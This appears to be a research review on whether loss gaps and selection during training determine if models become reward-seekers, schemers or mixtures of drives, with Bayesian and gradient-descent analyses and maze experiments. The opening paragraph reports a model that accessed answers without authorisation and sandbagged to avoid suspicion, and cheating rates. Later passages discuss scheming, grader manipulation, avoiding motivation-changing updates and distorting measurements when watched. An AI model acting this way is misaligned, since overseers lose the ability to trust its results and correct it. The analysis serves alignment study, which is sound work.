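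Some of the most striking reports cover only finished models and don't measure change over time. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. Differences between finished models could come from their data, size or safety training, so estimating selection would require running the same test on earlier checkpoints of each model.

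## Whether a measured gap settles which motivation training produces

Even if alignment researchers knew the exact loss gap between two motivations and the noise of training, they would still disagree about which motivation to expect. Many of them argue that training will probably produce a certain kind of model because that kind would score better. This is called a selection argument, and its defenders think a lower loss is strong evidence by itself. Sceptics think the outcome depends on which models lie near the path training takes through parameter space, so training may never reach a better model far from that path.

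### Lower loss as a reason to expect a model

The defenders argue that because gradient steps lower the loss, model A having a lower loss than model B is a direct reason to expect training to produce A. They concede that this doesn't guarantee A, because the loss landscape has ridges and dips where training can get stuck. But they think this general possibility doesn't cancel the reason to expect A, and that a sceptic should point to a particular obstacle between training and A.

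Defenders apply this to reward-seeking. Graders make mistakes, so a model that understands its situation and does whatever it expects the grader to reward will tend to outscore a model that just tries to complete the task. They therefore expect gradient descent to move models towards reward-seeking over time, perhaps through a series of small habits.

Sceptics reply that an update mostly adjusts the computations that produced the rewarded behaviour. If a model earns reward by turning right towards the exit of a maze, the update strengthens the computations it used to locate the exit. The model had to distinguish exits from walls to find its way, but it didn't have to represent the computer that records its reward, so sceptics see no reason why that record should become its goal.

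Defenders think this objection proves too much, because a language model has no notion of what words mean before training, yet training on text has produced models that appear to use meaning. Sceptics answer that predicting text gives a model an exact gradient towards the correct token, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries. Defenders respond that a model can try reward-seeking without unusual exploration, because unless the grader is perfect, some ordinary rollouts will satisfy it without completing the task, or complete the task without satisfying it.

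How often the model tries a behaviour matters a lot here, because training can't directly reinforce a behaviour that never appears, however large its reward gap. The OLMo 2 run described earlier had about two million rollouts, so a behaviour that appears in one rollout in 1,000 would turn up about 2,000 times. One that appears in one rollout in ten million would have an 82% chance of never turning up.

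A capable model might keep itself away from a high reward. In one sceptic's example, an agent has been trained to collect raspberries for a reward of 1, and a blueberry worth 100 now lies at the end of a maze. If the agent foresees that reaching the blueberry would change its motivations, it can stay out of the maze, so training never reinforces getting the blueberry. A critic replied that an agent able to foresee its own updates could also foresee the reward. The critic bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry. But an agent can foresee a reward without valuing it, just as some people avoid an addictive drug because they know they would come to want it.

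Both sides also appeal to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Sceptics point out that people mostly pursue other things. Defenders reply that people have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. At the least, evolution shows that a very long period of selection for one outcome can fail to make that outcome a creature's main goal.

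### Whether training can reach the better model

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "selects for". *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post that describes reinforcement learning as selection, explains that the model never receives its reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to change the model's parameters, much as a breeder could produce obedient dogs by breeding only those that sit on command, without giving any a biscuit. The post concludes that reinforcement learning will "obviously" exert selection pressure towards a model whose internal goal closely matches the reward.

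A commenter objected that this depends on the neighbouring models, because if they all score badly, no path leads to the high-scoring one. The author replied that "selection pressure" meant only that such a model would score well, and that it was an open question whether gradient descent would reach it. A loss gap measures how well a model would score, so it leaves that question open.

Suppose an honest model earns an average reward of 0.70, a clumsy manipulator 0.50 because the grader often catches it, and a skilled manipulator 0.80 (invented figures). The reward gap between the honest model and the skilled manipulator is 0.10 in favour of manipulation. But if a model can only become a skilled manipulator by first being a clumsy one, the gradient at the honest model points away from manipulation. A sceptic can therefore argue that training will never produce the skilled manipulator, provided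 developers reliably punish early attempts.

The argument assumes that skill at manipulation grows gradually as the parameters change, and other researchers doubt this. A model may learn to predict people's reactions because that helps with honest work. A small change could then redirect that skill to manipulation, and the model would never go through a stage of manipulating clumsily.

Even when two models score the same, gradient descent may reach one more easily than the other. If slightly less competent versions of a model fail badly, they get low reward, and gradient descent is less likely to reach that model. For this reason, one commenter suggested training against deception early, while a model is still bad at it and easy to catch, but called the idea speculative.

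In a debate about Carlsmith's report, a sceptic attacked selection arguments more broadly. People making these arguments often imagine two algorithms, reason in plain English that one would get a lower loss, and conclude that training will favour it. The sceptic thinks loss doesn't constrain training that tightly. Developers often stop training before the loss has levelled off. A small network trained to imitate a larger one can also reach a much lower loss than the same network trained from scratch on the data alone, so ordinary training can miss better parameters that the small network could have had.

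Theory isn't precise enough either. According to the sceptic, the best theoretical guarantees at the time could show only that a network for recognising handwritten digits would misclassify at most 2.7% of images, when its actual error rate was 2%. That uncertainty is far larger than the gaps in arguments about scheming.

A defender replied that training balances low loss against the network's inductive biases, its tendencies to learn some solutions more easily than others. No one knows the exact balance, so the defender fixed one side of it. One can take the performance of a powerful future model as given and ask which model that performs this well is easiest to learn, or fix how easy a model must be to learn and ask which has the lowest loss. The defender added that a model can score well without trying to, so pressure for low loss doesn't necessarily favor reward-seeking.

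The sceptic says we don't know that training strikes such a balance, because each update only reduces the loss on one batch, in the direction that is steepest at the current parameters. This is a fair objection to comparing any two models someone can describe, whether or not training could reach them, but it is weaker when training can demonstrably reach both, as with twins that came from the same checkpoint and have similar parameters.

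### Motivations that fit equally well

If the loss gap between two motivations is zero, even someone who defends selection arguments can't use it to tell which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), whose behavioural selection model supplied the earlier definition of motivation, argue that several very different motivations could all score close to the maximum.

In their model, a motivation is a pattern of thinking that competes for influence over the AI's behaviour. A pattern gains influence in the deployed AI when the actions it chooses earn reward. A reward-seeker does well because it aims at reward. A schemer does well because it pursues reward to gain influence in deployment, which would help it gain power. A mixture of narrower drives, such as writing code that passes the visible tests and flattering the user, can also do well if training has tuned each drive closely enough.

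If there is only one best way to act in training, the mixture, the reward-seeker and the schemer will all act that way, and the reward gaps between them will be zero, as in the gold-coin example. Which one training produces then depends on the prior, meaning how likely the network was to develop each one before selection took effect. If the prior odds of the three are 90 to 9 to 1, they will still be 90 to 9 to 1 after selection, because all three score the same.

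In deployment, a reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, and a schemer would look for chances to gain power. A model with a mixture of drives tuned to the training tasks would be less likely to pursue a strategy unlike anything it had done before.

One could reply that different motivations fit training equally well only in an idealised case, and that gaps reappear when models have limited time and make mistakes. For example, Carlsmith's speed argument is that a schemer has to reason about more than the task. A reward-seeker may also need extra reasoning to work out what the grader will reward.

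Mistakes could produce larger gaps. Suppose a reward-seeker correctly guesses what the grader wants on 99% of tasks and earns nothing on the rest, while a mixture of drives earns full reward on 97% of tasks and half on the rest. The reward-seeker averages 0.990 and the mixture 0.985, a gap of 0.005. If the reward-seeker guessed correctly on only 95% of tasks, the mixture would lead by 0.035. The order could reverse as the model gets better at reasoning, and the claim that the two are equally fit is most plausible for a capable model late in training.

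The outcome then depends on both the prior and the gap. Under the replicator dynamics described earlier, a reward gap of 0.005 would take $\ln(10)/0.005\approx460$ units of time to cancel prior odds of 10 to 1, and twice as long to cancel odds of 100 to 1. A researcher who knew the gap exactly would still need the prior, which none of the five methods measures directly.

According to a later clarification of the behavioural selection model, selection during training may not be the main cause of an AI's motivations. The model leaves out reflection, in which an AI thinks about what it wants and changes its mind. It also leaves out anything like culture. Natural selection helps to explain why people vary in curiosity or in their desire for children, but much of human motivation comes from the societies people live in. AI systems with longer memories and more contact with one another might likewise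 keep changing after deployment, and a loss gap from the training run would not predict those changes.

### The Bayesian calculation

Bayesian inference gives an exact rule for weighing a loss gap against a prior. Because loss is a negative log probability, a model with average loss $L$ gives $N$ tokens of training text a total probability of $e^{-NL}$. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the prior volumes of two kinds of model, meaning the share of the prior that falls on parameters of each kind. If every model of one kind has the same loss, the odds after seeing the data are

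$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}=e^{-N\Delta}\,\frac{V_A}{V_B},$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss gap, positive if A does worse.

Because $N$ is so large, tiny gaps become decisive. Suppose A's loss is higher by one millionth of a nat and the training data contain ten trillion tokens. The exponent is then

$$N\Delta=10^{13}\times10^{-6}=10^7.$$

With equal priors, the odds against A would be N to one, where N has about 4.3 million digits. If training worked like this, it would have almost no slack, and even the smallest loss gaps discussed in arguments about scheming could determine which motivation it produces.

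A prior could still outweigh the gap if A were much simpler than B. With $N$ tokens, the data typically determine an ordinary parameter to within a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. Leaving one parameter free therefore multiplies the volume of suitable models by roughly $\sqrt N$, which adds

$$\tfrac12\ln N\approx15$$

to the logarithm of the odds when $N$ is ten trillion. The table shows how large a loss gap this advantage could cancel.

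| Parameters that A leaves free and B doesn't | Advantage in log-odds | Largest loss gap it cancels, in nats |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 15 | 0.0000000000015 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.0000000015 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 million | 0.0000015 |
| 67,000,000 | 1 billion | 0.0001 |

The third row bears on Carlsmith's estimate that a schemer's simpler goal might save at most 0.0001% of the parameters, or one million in a model with a trillion parameters. The saving could then outweigh a loss gap of one millionth of a nat but not one of ten millionths, so the answer would depend on the size of the gap, which no one has measured. The estimate of 15 per parameter is generous, because many parameters in a real network make little difference and don't need such precise values.

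In the formula, $\Delta$ has to be the gap on the actual training tokens, which could differ from the average gap over all the text the developer might have used. If the per-token difference between the paired losses has a standard deviation of $s_d$ and the tokens are independent, chance moves the exponent by about $s_d\sqrt N$, or 1.6 million with the earlier figure of 0.5 for $s_d$. Chance is very unlikely to reverse the sign of an exponent of ten million, but a gap ten times smaller would have an expected exponent of only one million. About a quarter of the time, Bayesian inference would then strongly favour the model that does worse on average.

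Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the formula so neatly, because a reward is usually not the logarithm of a probability.

### Why gradient descent need not follow it

Bayesian inference compares every possible set of parameters, while stochastic gradient descent follows one path, basing each step only on the slope at its current point, estimated from a random batch of data.

The difference is large even in a simple valley, where gradient descent has time to explore all the nearby parameters. In that case, the factor for a model with a gap of $\Delta$ is $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\tau$ reflects the noise of training. The Bayesian factor is $e^{-N\Delta}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. If $\tau$ is 0.001 nats, as in the earlier example, a model with a gap of one millionth of a nat is 99.9% as likely as the best one after gradient descent. To match Bayesian inference on ten trillion tokens,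 $\tau$ would have to be ten billion times smaller.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes experiments on degeneracy, another difference that affects models with the same loss. The experiments used artificial loss landscapes with only one or two parameters. Some minima were degenerate, meaning that the curvature was zero in at least one direction. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, predicts that when several minima have the same loss, the probability will eventually concentrate on the most degenerate one because more parameter values near it have nearly the same loss.

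Gradient descent sometimes moved from a less degenerate minimum to a more degenerate one. In one landscape, a ridge separated an ordinary minimum from a degenerate one. When the learning rate was high enough, almost all the paths that started near the ordinary minimum soon crossed the ridge. But when both minima were degenerate, no path that started near the less degenerate one left it during the simulations. Adding momentum, which carries some of each step over into the next, didn't change this.

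The two-parameter landscapes had a line of minima leading to a more degenerate point. When the loss curved upwards on either side of the line, random noise kept pushing the path off the line, and the slope then brought it back slightly closer to the point. When the sides were too flat to have any curvature, the path stopped as it approached the line, even though no ridge blocked it.

A model with one parameter $w$ shows why flatness can have this effect. Suppose it predicts $f(w)x$ for an input $x$, while the correct answer is just random noise $\eta$ that averages zero. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on one example is

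$$f(w)f'(w)x^2-\eta f'(w)x.$$

When $f(w)=w$, the second term is $-\eta x$, so noise keeps moving the parameter even at the minimum. When $f(w)=w^2$, the gradient is $2w^3x^2-2w\eta x$. Both the slope and the noise vanish at $w=0$, so nothing moves the parameter to a better-connected or more degenerate minimum. The researchers show that this holds more generally for models of this type, because near a minimum the size of the noise follows the curvature.

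Larger batches made paths only slightly less likely to escape from a minimum, which complicates the idea that they reduce slack. The learning rate and the sharpness of the minimum mattered much more. Sharpness also mattered more than the height of the ridge, since raising the ridge in this landscape made the minimum sharper and easier to leave. A researcher who knew only the loss at two minima could not have predicted which paths would move between them.

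It is unclear how far this carries over to real networks, because with billions of parameters there may nearly always be some direction with enough curvature for the noise to act on. *My impression of singular learning theory* also questions the theory itself. The writer can see why gradient descent would favour broad basins in general, but not what would draw it to the special points that dominate the Bayesian average. Together, this doubt and the experiments are a good reason not to read the Bayesian odds as a forecast of a training run. They don't show that gradient descent ignores small gaps, since small pushes can still add up.

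### Evidence on training order

If training is path-dependent, two models trained on the same data in different orders could end up with different motivations. Researchers disagree about how common path dependence is. One view is that supervised learning has little of it, because each piece of data produces much the same gradient whenever it appears in training. Reinforcement learning may have more, because what a model has already learned affects what it tries next, and therefore what it trains on.

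Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with small networks that navigate mazes. Each maze contained a goal object with a colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence, with three million steps for each goal. In some of the training, the maze also held a second object that gave no reward.

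The researchers then placed each of the 298 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more common choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

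Agents often still favoured the colour or shape of their first goal after a second stage of training on an object that had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new feature. Reversing the order of such goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young explain these results with a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, although the network has 4.8 million parameters. The value of an object is the sum of its features' values, adjusted for how easily agents learn each feature and how often they confuse one with another. The method then simulates training by changing the ten numbers in whichever direction would earn more reward.

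In the simplest version, training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target $v$. Let $w$ be the list of feature values and let $\phi$ have a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for the rest. If agents learn all features equally easily and never confuse them, a completed stage of training changes $w$ to

$$w+\frac{v-\phi\cdot w}{|\phi|^2}\,\phi.$$

Suppose an agent starts with every value at zero and trains first on a black diamond, then on a black cross. The first stage gives black and diamond a value of $0.5v$ each. The black cross is then worth $0.5v$ because it is black, so the second stage adds only another $0.5v$, split equally between black and cross. The table compares the result with those from the other possible orders.

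| Training | Value of black | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black diamond, then black cross | $0.75v$ | $0.50v$ | $0.25v$ |
| Black cross, then black diamond | $0.75v$ | $0.25v$ | $0.50v$ |
| Both goals at once | $0.67v$ | $0.33v$ | $0.33v$ |

In the first row, the black diamond is worth $1.25v$ at the end and the black cross is worth $v$, so the agent would prefer its first goal, the diamond, to its most recent one, the cross. It would still earn as much reward in the second stage as the method allows. An agent trained only on the cross would earn just as much in that stage but would prefer the cross. The second-stage reward gap between the two agents is zero, so only their training histories explain why their preferences differ.

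Brown and Young fitted the full method's 57 settings to all the agents together, and the method predicted the agents' preferences better than several alternatives did. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it could also predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, which is good evidence that earlier training matters.

The evidence that order matters is weaker. A version of the method that included both goals but ignored their order predicted preferences almost as well as the full method. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains a fairly small part of the variation, and that their method may not fully capture this effect. They trained each agent with only one seed, so they couldn't directly compare the effect of order with the variation between runs. They argue that having many similar combinations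 of goals partly makes up for this.

These results support part of the sceptics' case, since agents with equal reward on their final task can want different things because of earlier training. They also suggest that researchers could predict these differences from the training history, which would make path dependence less of an obstacle. But the agents were small image-processing networks with no beliefs about graders or training, so the study can't show whether a reward-seeker or a schemer would keep its motivation similarly. A more capable model that knew researchers were measuring its motivations could also distort the measurement by changing its behaviour.
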